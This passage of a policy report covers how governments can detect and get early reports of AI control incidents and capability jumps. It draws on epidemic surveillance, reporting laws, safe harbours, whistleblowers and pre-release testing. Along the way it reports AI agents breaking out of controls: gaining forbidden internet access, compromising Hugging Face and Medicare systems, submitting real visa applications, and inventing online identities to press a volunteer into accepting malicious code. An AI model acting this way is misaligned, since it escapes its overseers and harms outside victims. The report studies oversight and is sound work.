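Notification met its target most often even though it had by far the shortest time limit, probably because it takes little more than a phone call to a known number. If success at each stage had been independent of the others, about 19% of events would have met all three targets. In fact, 27% did, so places that are quick at one stage may tend to be quick at the rest, though 41 events are too few to be confident of this.

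The Medicare case missed the detection target by up to 47 days and the notification target by at least 28. The Hugging Face case comes close to meeting the targets, but only if the count starts on 11 July, when the compromise began. OpenAI's alert came eight days later, and the company told Hugging Face the day after that. By 25 July it had stopped all training of the main model involved. Detection took 11 days if counted from 8 July, when the agents reached the open internet, and 54 days if counted from the signal of 26 May. Anyone who adopts the target for AI has to define when an event begins, and developers will have reason to prefer a late date.

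A seven-day standard for detection is arguably too lenient for a developer, which can log everything its agents do, whereas a health ministry has to wait for people to fall ill. It is certainly too lenient for model theft, because a thief can copy a model in hours. As a first standard, it would still have been much better than most of what happened in 2026.

### Counting incidents that nobody has reported yet

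Late reports also distort a unit's picture of the present. The most recent months always look quiet, because most of the reports about them have not arrived. Epidemiologists correct for this by dividing the reports they have by the share they would expect to have by now:

N = n / F(t)

Here n is the number of reports so far about events that happened t days ago, F(t) is the share of reports that arrive within t days, and N is the estimated true number.

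The 2026 table gives very rough values for F. One of the five episodes reached those affected within 30 days, and three did within 90, if the Gemini case counts as slow and the visa case runs from May. So F(30) is about 0.2 and F(90) is about 0.6. Suppose a unit has four reports of incidents that happened 30 days ago. The estimated total is 4 / 0.2 = 20, so about sixteen reports are still to come. If twelve have arrived by day 90, the estimated total is again 12 / 0.6 = 20, and the unit has some reason to trust its F.

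The estimate is much less precise at 30 days than at 90. If each incident has the same independent chance of being reported in time, the standard error is √(n(1 − F)) / F, which is about nine incidents at 30 days and about four at 90. Receiving no reports is even weaker evidence, because with F at 0.2, ten real incidents would produce no reports in the first month about one time in nine.

The formula covers only incidents that somebody eventually reports, so N leaves out any that a company never finds or discloses. F also changes when developers change their behaviour, as it did when several searched their old logs after July. A unit that calculates F from recent incidents will set it too high, because the slowest reports about them have not arrived yet. It should calculate F from older incidents and treat N as a lower bound.

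### What a week is worth

The clearest estimate of the harm caused by delay comes from COVID-19. In *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, Lai and colleagues (2020) used mobile phone records of people's movements to model how infections spread between and within Chinese cities. They then reran the model with different start dates for China's combined measures of travel restrictions, finding and isolating cases, and limits on contact.

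| Start of measures | Estimated effect on cases by the end of February 2020 |
|---|---|
| Three weeks earlier | 95% fewer |
| Two weeks earlier | 86% fewer |
| One week earlier | 66% fewer |
| One week later | 3 times as many |
| Two weeks later | 7 times as many |
| Three weeks later | 18 times as many |

A week's difference changed the total by a factor of about three, consistent with cases doubling every four to five days. This estimate comes from a simulation and is in a sense generous, because it assumes that officials and the public would have done the same things just as thoroughly earlier, when officials knew less and the public was less frightened. Even if the true benefit was half as large, few other decisions that winter could have mattered as much.

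Unlike an epidemic, where every day of delay makes the next day worse from the start, a new AI capability may do little harm while one careful developer holds it. The danger then rises steeply when others get it. Delay in responding to a capability jump mostly uses up preparation time, so a response unit needs to know how much of that time it has.

### The time budget

The preparation time left equals the time until the capability is widely available, minus the total delay before anyone acts. Both must be measured from the day the capability first exists.

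Suppose a dangerous capability will be widely available after 180 days. If the first protective step in the Medicare case had come two and a half weeks after the prime minister's office heard, the delay would have been about 110 days. A delay that long would leave 70 days to prepare. A delay of 15 days, the sum of the three limits in the 7-1-7 target, would leave 165. Hospitals, banks and software makers would then have more than twice as long to prepare, without anyone having to slow down a developer.

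Whether 180 days is realistic depends largely on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Edwards and Emberson's May 2026 estimate of four months. If that lag is measured between public releases, the time a developer uses a model privately beforehand must be added. Anthropic's staff used an early version of Mythos Preview for 42 days before the announcement, so a similar case would give about 160 days.

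| Time until widely available | Left after a 110-day delay | Left after a 15-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days (assumed) | 70 | 165 |
| 160 days (four-month lag plus six weeks of private use) | 50 | 145 |
| 120 days (four-month lag, immediate release) | 10 | 105 |
| 60 days (a rival releases early, or a thief leaks the model) | None, 50 days late | 45 |

Open models' four-month lag is an average across many abilities, and they may take longer to copy a real jump. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability. If open models stay four months behind the trend rather than the leader, they would need about eleven months to match it. That estimate is optimistic, and it ignores other routes. A closed model on general sale also makes a capability widely available, as GPT-5.5 did. A unit should plan for whichever route looks fastest.

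How useful the remaining days are depends on the threat. Vaccines take much longer than software patches, so even the 15-day delay may leave too little time to respond to a biological threat. Governments therefore have to build most of their biological defences before any signal arrives.

The stages can overlap. A unit can warn a few defenders while it is still verifying a claim, as a hospital isolates a patient before the laboratory result comes back. This will cause some false alarms, but they do little harm if the early steps are mild. Since a day saved at any stage adds a day of preparation, a government should start with the delays that are easiest to cut, which are probably those caused by messages waiting in its own inboxes.

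### If AI research speeds itself up

All these figures assume that AI progress continues at about its present speed. Chan and 21 co-authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, consider what happens if it speeds up in an "intelligence explosion". AI systems would then do the research that produces better AI systems, and years of progress would happen in months or less.

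AI systems wrote over 80% of the approved code at Anthropic in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. By August 2026, they were also completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

Whether this feeds on itself depends mainly on the returns to research effort, which the paper calls r. Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Once AI systems do all the research, better software also means more research labour. Each doubling then comes sooner than the last if r is above 1, but if r is below 1, good ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows. Ho and Whitfill (2025) produced central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, the pace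 of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year's progress at today's speed would take about five weeks.

At that pace, a government with a 110-day delay would be behind by as much progress as AI now makes in three years. With a 15-day delay, it would be behind by about five months of progress at today's pace, roughly how far open-weight models now trail closed ones.

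Several things could prevent this, and the estimates of r rest on limited data. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, the available evidence suggests that software alone could not set off an explosion. Large training runs can take three months or more, although developers can improve a finished model without repeating them. Chan and colleagues also say that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level an explosion would need, though they think newer systems are getting close. Governments can reasonably treat the tenfold figure as a scenario to plan for, not a forecast.

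Faster research could shorten or lengthen the open-weight lag, depending on which developers speed up. If every developer sped up tenfold, a four-month lag would shrink to about twelve days. If only the leading company sped up, open models could fall further behind, and the government would have longer before each capability spread. But it would still face a second jump, and perhaps a third, before it had finished responding to the first, and it would depend even more on what that company chose to tell it.

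Developers use their newest systems internally first, so outsiders could miss much of this acceleration. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on it, including the share of research contributions that AI systems make and the pace of efficiency gains. They also argue that governments must prepare emergency plans in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, because normal policymaking would be too slow once the acceleration began.

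## Making developers report early

In 2026, a developer whose AI agent broke into someone else's computers usually had no clear legal duty to tell any government. Officials learned of these break-ins from companies that chose to report them, or from victims. The obvious remedy is a duty to report, and whoever drafts it has to decide what developers must report, how soon, to which office and in what form, and what happens to a company after it reports.

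### What developers should have to report

The narrowest reporting duty covers only harm, such as a death or a power cut. It is easy to define, but the report comes too late to warn anyone. Lawmakers can widen the duty to control incidents, whether or not anyone gets hurt, and then to near misses, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts as incidents. The widest duty also covers dangerous capabilities that have caused no event, such as those of Claude Mythos Preview in April.

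The choice would have mattered in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. A duty limited to harm could not have applied before 20 July, when OpenAI recognised its own agents in the attack. A 72-hour duty covering control incidents would have required OpenAI to report its agents' forbidden internet access of 26 May by 29 May, six weeks before the agents began compromising Hugging Face's systems.

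That assumes someone at OpenAI would have recognised the event as reportable, which is doubtful given the company's response at the time. The definition of a reportable event has to be concrete enough for an on-call engineer to apply. "An agent reached a network it was not supposed to reach" is easier to apply than "a significant loss of control".

Broad reporting duties also produce more reports than a small government team can read, because a developer with billions of training and evaluation runs will log near misses constantly. A law could, for example, require a call within 24 hours when a control incident reaches an outside system, a report within 72 hours when it stays inside the company, and a monthly summary of near misses.

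### The rules as they stand

Most current rules sit near the narrow end.

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline | Would it have caught the 2026 incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None clearly |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Essentially the same | 72 hours | None clearly |
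| Illinois's SB 315 (from 2027) | Essentially the same | 72 hours | None clearly |
| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" | Without undue delay | Hugging Face, disputed |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, 5 for a cybersecurity breach | Hugging Face probably, other break-ins arguably |
| US task force's demand, October 2026 | Incidents involving a company's models | Immediately | All of them, but without the force of law |

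SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are unauthorised access to or theft of a model's parameters, and loss of control of a model, when either results in death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

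Only that last kind can cover an event with no victims, and OpenAI's agents arguably came close to it. But California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the think tank GovAI. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met California's definition, which New York and Illinois largely share. The wording on theft is worse for a response unit, because if a thief copied a frontier model's parameters, the developer would owe California no report under that clause until somebody was hurt.

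State penalties are small for a frontier developer. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it has had this power only since 2 August 2026.

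Shorter deadlines would also have removed less than half of the delay in the Medicare case. The prime minister's office heard about the break-in 92 days after it happened. OpenAI had found it by 12 August. If every break-in had been reportable and Australia had had an office reading its messages around the clock, the news would have reached the prime minister's office after about 69 days under a 15-day deadline, or about 57 days under a 72-hour deadline. Much of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the break-in, and none of these rules sets a deadline for noticing. A law could add one by requiring developers to review the logs of high-risk agents within, say, seven days, as in the 7-1-7 target.

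GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, where most of the 2026 cases happened. It also recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer, which Hugging Face needed in July. The brief also proposes fixed rules on which data developers must keep, independent investigation of serious cases, and follow-up to ensure that companies fix what failed and that other developers hear about it.

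### The EU's investigation of OpenAI

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The break-in arguably led to none of these. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

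The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, is more specific. It requires a developer to send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. In the Hugging Face case, that report would have been due by 25 July. The developer then sends updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. This staging is sensible because it lets a company report early, with few details, before it knows the cause.

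The investigation could lead developers to write better reports by showing them that vague ones bring trouble. It could also convince them that the safest course in a doubtful case is to argue that the definition does not apply and send nothing. The AI Office can make that less likely by saying clearly which facts it expected in the first report and which could have waited. GovAI also notes a gap in the EU regime, which does not require an independent outside investigation or oblige developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

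### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted real visa applications, the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" from companies (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October.

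"Immediately" is the shortest deadline anyone has proposed and the hardest to enforce. The demand doesn't specify whether the time starts with the first alert or with a confirmed finding. Officials do have ways to punish a company that ignores them. In an interview described in The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said he would use export controls and other executive tools against companies that did not cooperate. Such threats may make companies report, but probably only after a thorough legal review.

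The task force assigned Michael to build the reporting system, which should provide early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. In mid-November he was still working with AI companies on a standard protocol, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on an app-building company's site. Until he finishes, developers are required to call at once but have no common format for the call.

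### What the October key practices ask for

On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA filled part of this gap with a voluntary document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, houses the renamed CAISI. The document describes ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for AI.

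Its definition of a control incident has several parts that a reporting law could borrow. The agent's action must be significant and uninstructed, meaning that neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The action must also compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures that the operator set to define the task or maintain human oversight. An incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

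By this definition, the Medicare, Hugging Face and visa cases look like control incidents, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police probably does too. OpenAI's internal discoveries of 26 May and 5 July would also count. A jailbreak would not, because a person is directing the model, so a response unit needs a separate category for misuse. Ordinary cybersecurity rules don't fully cover control incidents because they protect the system under attack. In a control incident, the AI system causes the harm and may do so without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment.

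The agencies' descriptions of control incidents vary slightly. In its announcement of the guidance, NSA (2026) describes them as actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. A company reading only that sentence might not report an agent that took over an internal server but harmed no one. In the guidance, the agencies also ask each developer to set its own severity scores and leave a shared scale for later work, so two companies could grade the same event differently.

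On evidence, the guidance Hoefer describes calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, root-cause analysis and a report after the event. The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure, machines that a developer discards after a test, which limits what an agent can hide or leave behind. Discarding the machines could also erase the record of what the agent did, so developers have to arrange in advance for the logs to go somewhere else while the test is running.

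The agencies advise developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. They also want every developer to have an inbound channel, so that an outsider who finds a stray agent can reach the right team. Developers can share incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA or CISA. A developer reporting an emergency in the middle of the night shouldn't have to choose among three agencies, so a response unit should publish one phone number and forward reports to the agencies itself.

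That office should also keep formal reports separate from routine information sharing. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a May workshop, describes information sharing as continuous and running in several directions, and an incident report as a formal notification to a designated authority. If developers can't tell whether they are sharing information or filing a report, they may treat every informal conversation as a legal risk.

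### Reporting a capability before anything happens

None of these incident rules would have required Anthropic to tell anyone about Mythos Preview. The closest requirement in American law is in SB 53, which makes large developers send California summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, but normally only every three months, which is too infrequent to serve as an alarm. Through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, members including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share "capabilities of concern", threats and vulnerabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025), an AI safety non-profit, says it is unclear how they use the agreement.

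The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposed a full design for this while President Biden's AI order was still in force. The design separates finders, who first notice a capability, from coordinators, who sort the reports, and defenders, who can act on them. Finders include company staff, government testers, contractors and independent researchers. For example, if a company found that a new model could break into simulated networks, it would tell the coordinator, which would pass the report to CISA. CISA would check the claim and arrange for the developer and infrastructure companies to use the model to find and patch weak systems. Anthropic organised something close to this itself in April.

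The Federation wanted Congress to make reporting compulsory for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, would coordinate the reporting, with an initial $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report, a reasonable price if even one report gives defenders an extra month. The bureau was a natural choice because President Biden's order already required developers to send it such reports. The memo warned that a later administration might cancel the order, and President Trump did so in January 2025.

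A compute threshold determines which companies have to report, but not when. The best trigger for a report may be a decision the developer has already made. For example, a law could require a report within 24 hours whenever a company restricts a model's internal use or release because of its capabilities. Such a rule would probably have produced a report on Mythos Preview in February, six weeks before the announcement. But a company could avoid reporting by not taking precautions, so the rule would also need a trigger based on test results.

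### SARS, Omicron and the price of candour

The first known SARS patient fell ill in Guangdong province in November 2002. Chinese rules treated an infectious outbreak as a state secret until the health ministry announced it. WHO picked up rumours on 10 February 2003, and the next day China reported 305 cases and five deaths. On 21 February an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

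Officials in Beijing kept understating their SARS case numbers until April, when Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told journalists that one army hospital had about 60 patients. The government then removed the health minister and the city's mayor, and raised Beijing's count from 37 cases to 339. The epidemic eventually infected about 8,100 people and killed 774.

South Africa behaved very differently in 2021. Its scientists identified a heavily mutated coronavirus variant, soon named Omicron, and the government told WHO on 24 November and the public a day later. That evening Britain announced that it would halt flights from six southern African countries, and the United States and the European Union soon imposed their own restrictions. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill at genetic sequencing. Dutch laboratories then found Omicron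 in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so the variant was in Europe before South Africa reported it. Britain removed the last African countries from its travel list on 15 December, when Omicron was already spreading quickly there.

An official comparing the two cases might decide to keep quiet. In China the penalty for concealment came months later and might never have come without Jiang, while South Africa was penalized within a day for following the International Health Regulations. AI developers have similar examples. OpenAI reported to Brussels and was then investigated. Anthropic briefed Washington in April, and in June the government forced two of the company's models offline. Other companies will have noticed these actions, whether or not they were justified.

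Some reports will justify restrictions, so a unit can't promise that reporting will have no consequences, but it can promise to check rival models before acting against the reported one. Other developers may have similar models, just as the country that reported Omicron was not the only one that had it. GPT-5.5, for example, was close behind Mythos Preview on many tests. If officials restrict only the company that reported, they punish candour and leave much of the danger in place.

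### Whether a report should protect the company

Companies also stay silent because they fear legal liability. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper, proposed safe harbours, which would protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI recommends piloting the idea. In November the task force, which had been threatening companies a month earlier, also moved in this direction. According to Emergent, it advised federal agencies to set explicit limits on regulatory liability for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, for the next 12 months and possibly longer. Officials thought existing enforcement standards might be discouraging companies from sharing information.

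Such a shield could protect negligent companies. A company could skimp on containment, report each break-in promptly and face no penalty, while a competitor that paid for proper isolation would gain nothing. Victims might also lose evidence they need. This objection is strongest against blanket immunity, because the companies that most want it are likely to have the most to hide.

The November advice is narrower than that, and perhaps too narrow to help much. It concerns regulators, and a federal task force can't stop a private lawsuit or action by a state attorney general. Developers would still have the fear Hoefer describes, of handing a plaintiff a dated list of their own mistakes. Federal criminal law was not much of a threat to begin with. Prosecutors under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act have to show that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, and if an agent acted by itself,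 there may be no such person, as Fischer and Presta explain.

Other industries protect people who report early from some penalties. American pilots who send a safety report to NASA within ten days, for example, can avoid a penalty for an inadvertent violation, but not for a crime, an accident or a deliberate breach. NASA has no power to punish pilots. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats whether a regulator or a non-regulatory agency should receive reports as a basic design question.

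CIRCIA, a 2022 federal law on cyber incidents, keeps a company's report out of court but allows the underlying facts to be proved by other means. Such schemes can be slow to take effect, and the rule that would make CIRCIA reporting compulsory was still waiting for White House review in November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

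For AI too, it is better to protect the report and leave the conduct open to challenge. For example, a company would qualify for protection only if it reported within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion, told the truth and kept its logs. Victims could still sue over the break-in itself. The 24-hour deadline would have excluded OpenAI in the Medicare case, because it waited far too long to report. Nobody yet knows how many more reports this protection would bring from AI developers, which is a good reason for GovAI's pilots and the task force's 12-month limit.

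The 2024 paper also suggests a financial incentive that does not require immunity. Developers would pay a deposit when they joined the scheme and get it back in instalments for as long as they took part in good faith. The deposit would have to be very large to influence a frontier developer.

### Employees, contractors and outsiders

Jiang Yanyong reported what China's official system had not, and an AI unit should expect to need people like him. Employees often know of a problem before their company has agreed on what to say. In a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former staff of frontier companies wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

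SB 53 closes part of this gap. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. An engineer who maintains servers and notices agents leaving each other messages may have to rely on the ordinary rules. In the EU, the AI Office opened a confidential channel for AI whistleblowers in November 2025.

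CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, proposes a secure federal line that AI company staff could use to tell a body such as CAISI when their company breaks its stated commitments or threatens national security. Staff who used it would be protected from legal retaliation. CSET adds that payments may be appropriate, as in other sectors, because a whistleblower's career is likely to suffer. Payments would attract some weak claims, but a unit that checks its signals can tolerate those, and the more likely problem is that well-paid employees with stock options stay silent.

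Outside testers such as Irregular also need a direct way to report to the unit. A law could require them to send serious findings to the unit when they send them to their client, and could void any confidentiality clause that forbids this.

Some dangers have no developer to report them. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that freely available models running on local machines could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites this demonstration in arguing that open models and AI agents urgently need independent incident reporting. The unit's phone number should therefore be public, and its staff should take a call from a hospital technician as seriously as one from a chief executive.

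### An illustrative first report

The form below is illustrative and does not come from any existing law. In the example, a developer's on-call engineer finds late on a Saturday that a model still in training has taken over a test network. The engineer should be able to complete the form in about ten minutes or dictate it over the phone.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Caller | Head of the on-call safety team, with a number that someone will answer all night |
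| Type | New capability, plus a near miss |
| Times | Happened Saturday 21:10, noticed 23:40, reported Sunday 01:15 |
| Model | Unreleased, Friday's version, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| What it did | Took control of all 30 machines in a test network, which no earlier model had managed, then tried to contact an outside server |
| Instructions and limits | Attack the test network only, no internet access |
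| Confidence | Takeover confirmed in the logs, reason for the outside contact unknown |
| Others affected | None found so far, staff still checking |
| Current state | This run stopped at 23:52, two other runs of the same model continuing |
| Evidence | Logs copied to separate storage, automatic deletion switched off |
| Access and release | 40 staff and one outside tester, release planned in five weeks |
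| Do not pass on | The method of attack |
| Next update | Sunday 09:00 |

After reading the entry on current state, the duty officer can first ask why the other two runs are still going. The unit can use the three times to measure the delay at each stage and improve its estimate of how many incidents it has not yet heard about. The planned release date shows that defenders have at most five weeks. Technical detail can follow in the morning. CISA's cyber form now includes fields based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and those fields would suit a second report better than a 1 a.m. call.

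The caller may answer "unknown" in any field except the callback number and the time of the next update.

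## Detecting jumps without waiting for the developer

A reporting duty does not help when the developer has not noticed the jump, works abroad or prefers to stay quiet, so a response unit needs its own ways of detecting jumps. Public health officials had to solve the same problem in the 1990s, because governments often reported outbreaks late or not at all.

### How outbreak surveillance stopped relying on governments

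WHO used to wait for health ministries to report outbreaks, though newspapers often reported them first. In 1994 a group of scientists started ProMED, an email list whose expert moderators decided which reports of unusual disease to publish. Canada and WHO launched the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) in 1997 to search news reports for signs of outbreaks. WHO later estimated that more than 60% of its first reports of outbreaks came from unofficial sources. In May 2003, during the SARS outbreak, WHO's members formally asked it to take such sources into account, and the 2005 International Health Regulations made this permanent.

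In event-based surveillance, software collects thousands of articles a day in several languages and discards duplicates and irrelevant items, such as stories about "election fever". Analysts read the rest and judge whether the events reported are unusual for that place and season. They then look for a second source, often a local doctor, and alert people who can investigate.

### Who read the signal, and who could pass it on

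On 10 February 2003 Stephen Cunnion, a retired US Navy doctor, wrote to ProMED that an acquaintance had heard of deaths and closed hospitals in Guangzhou, and asked if anyone knew more. ProMED published his question that day, one day before China first reported the outbreak to WHO. GPHIN had come across the outbreak earlier, in a Chinese report of late November 2002 about influenza in Guangdong. But GPHIN then worked mainly in English and French, and no full translation was ready until January.

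GPHIN's later failure concerned the approval of alerts, not language. Its analysts sent alerts to subscribers abroad until the Public Health Agency of Canada moved approval up to senior management. The alerts stopped after 24 May 2019. On the night of 30 December, analysts found reports of pneumonia in Wuhan and passed them to Canadian officials, but no alert went abroad. The alerts resumed in August 2020, after *The Globe and Mail*, a Toronto newspaper, revealed the gap. An independent panel reviewed the episode in 2021 and found confusion over who could approve an alert. The missing alert probably did little harm, because others had the same news.

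Those others were quick. On 30 December Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause, and copies soon appeared on Chinese social media. Late that evening, New York time, HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital, flagged the news and rated its importance three out of five. ProMED published a fuller account within the hour. WHO asked China for verification on 1 January and declared an emergency on 30 January. The earliest known patients had been ill for about three weeks before these first alerts, and the declaration came a month after them. Better news scanning could have shortened only the first delay.

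Sewage testing gave London much earlier warning of polio in 2022 than it gave New York State. London had tested its sewage for poliovirus for years and normally found a few harmless traces of vaccine virus. From February, related strains kept appearing in the samples, which meant that people were probably infecting one another. The UK Health Security Agency announced this on 22 June, and in August London began offering boosters to children aged one to nine. Britain had no paralysed patient. New York State announced on 21 July that an unvaccinated man in Rockland County had polio. Laboratories tested sewage that the state had stored for tracking Covid-19 only after that announcement, and they eventually found the virus in a sample from April. The sample had been in a freezer for three months because nobody had the job of testing it for polio.

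In all these cases the information existed before officials acted on it. Success depended on whether someone had the job of reading it and the authority to pass it on. OpenAI's logs in the Medicare case, much like New York's freezer, held information that sat unexamined. A unit that buys more data without assigning people to read it will have the same problem.

### Government testers

For AI, the best-placed outsiders are government testers with access to a model before release. CAISI's predecessor signed the first US agreements in 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as providing for access to major new models before and after public release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*,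 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models. Developers often supply versions with weakened or removed safeguards, so testers can measure capabilities that the safeguards might otherwise hide. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from several agencies take part through a task force called TRAINS.

This can give the government weeks of warning, but the developer decides which version to send and when. The testers then have limited time to look for dangers they have thought of, and a better elicitation method may appear after they finish. UK AISI also depends on access that companies grant voluntarily.

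Testers can cause incidents too. In August UK AISI disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs (Nextgov, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026). In the worst case an agent invented online identities and pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions the institute listed and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, but it still could not fully explain why they turned to real targets. The tests did reveal behaviour that matters to a response unit, and the institute made it public.

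CAISI may be less free to do that. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June *Wall Street Journal* report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports of its model reviews while the government implemented a new executive order. In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), a Republican senator asked the White House to let CAISI keep testing and, as far as possible, keep publishing. Some results, such as a working method of attack, should stay secret. But if the pause also slows warnings to banks, hospitals or allied governments, CAISI will be like GPHIN's analysts in 2019, who could spot warning signs but not send out alerts.

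### Independent evaluators

Companies and non-profits also test frontier models, and some of them can publish without asking a government. Epoch AI produced the best public estimate of the Mythos jump this way. The contractor Irregular knew about breaches at four developers, while no single developer knew about all four.

Most independent evaluators get a model at or shortly before release, and those who get it earlier usually work under a confidentiality agreement with the company that pays them. Independent evaluators also have less money than the developer for long test runs, so their first results are likely to underestimate the model's capability. They are useful to a response unit mainly because they run the same tests on many companies' models and can notice when one stands out.

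### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order behind the new federal testing process on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with a model. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing, saying he did not want to hinder the American lead over China. The final order allows up to 30 days, which White House adviser David Sacks called a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

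Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the testing scheme, which has four main parts:

- *A classified benchmark.* Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA lead the design of a secret process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
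- *A threshold.* A model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
- *Voluntary access.* Developers can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and they can help to choose those partners.
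- *A ban on reading this as licensing.* Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a new model.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offers only three is still taking part. The window also ends when partners receive the model, which may be well before general sale. In the Mythos case, partners received it on 7 April, so a full window would have begun on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff started using an early version. Anthropic would have had to volunteer the full window, but officials would then have had a month to test the model and plan warnings, a large improvement on hearing of it just before the announcement.

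Keeping the test secret prevents developers from training models to pass it and avoids showing attackers which skills the government fears, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from developers. Involving them would add time, but they could check the test itself between releases, when no model is awaiting assessment.

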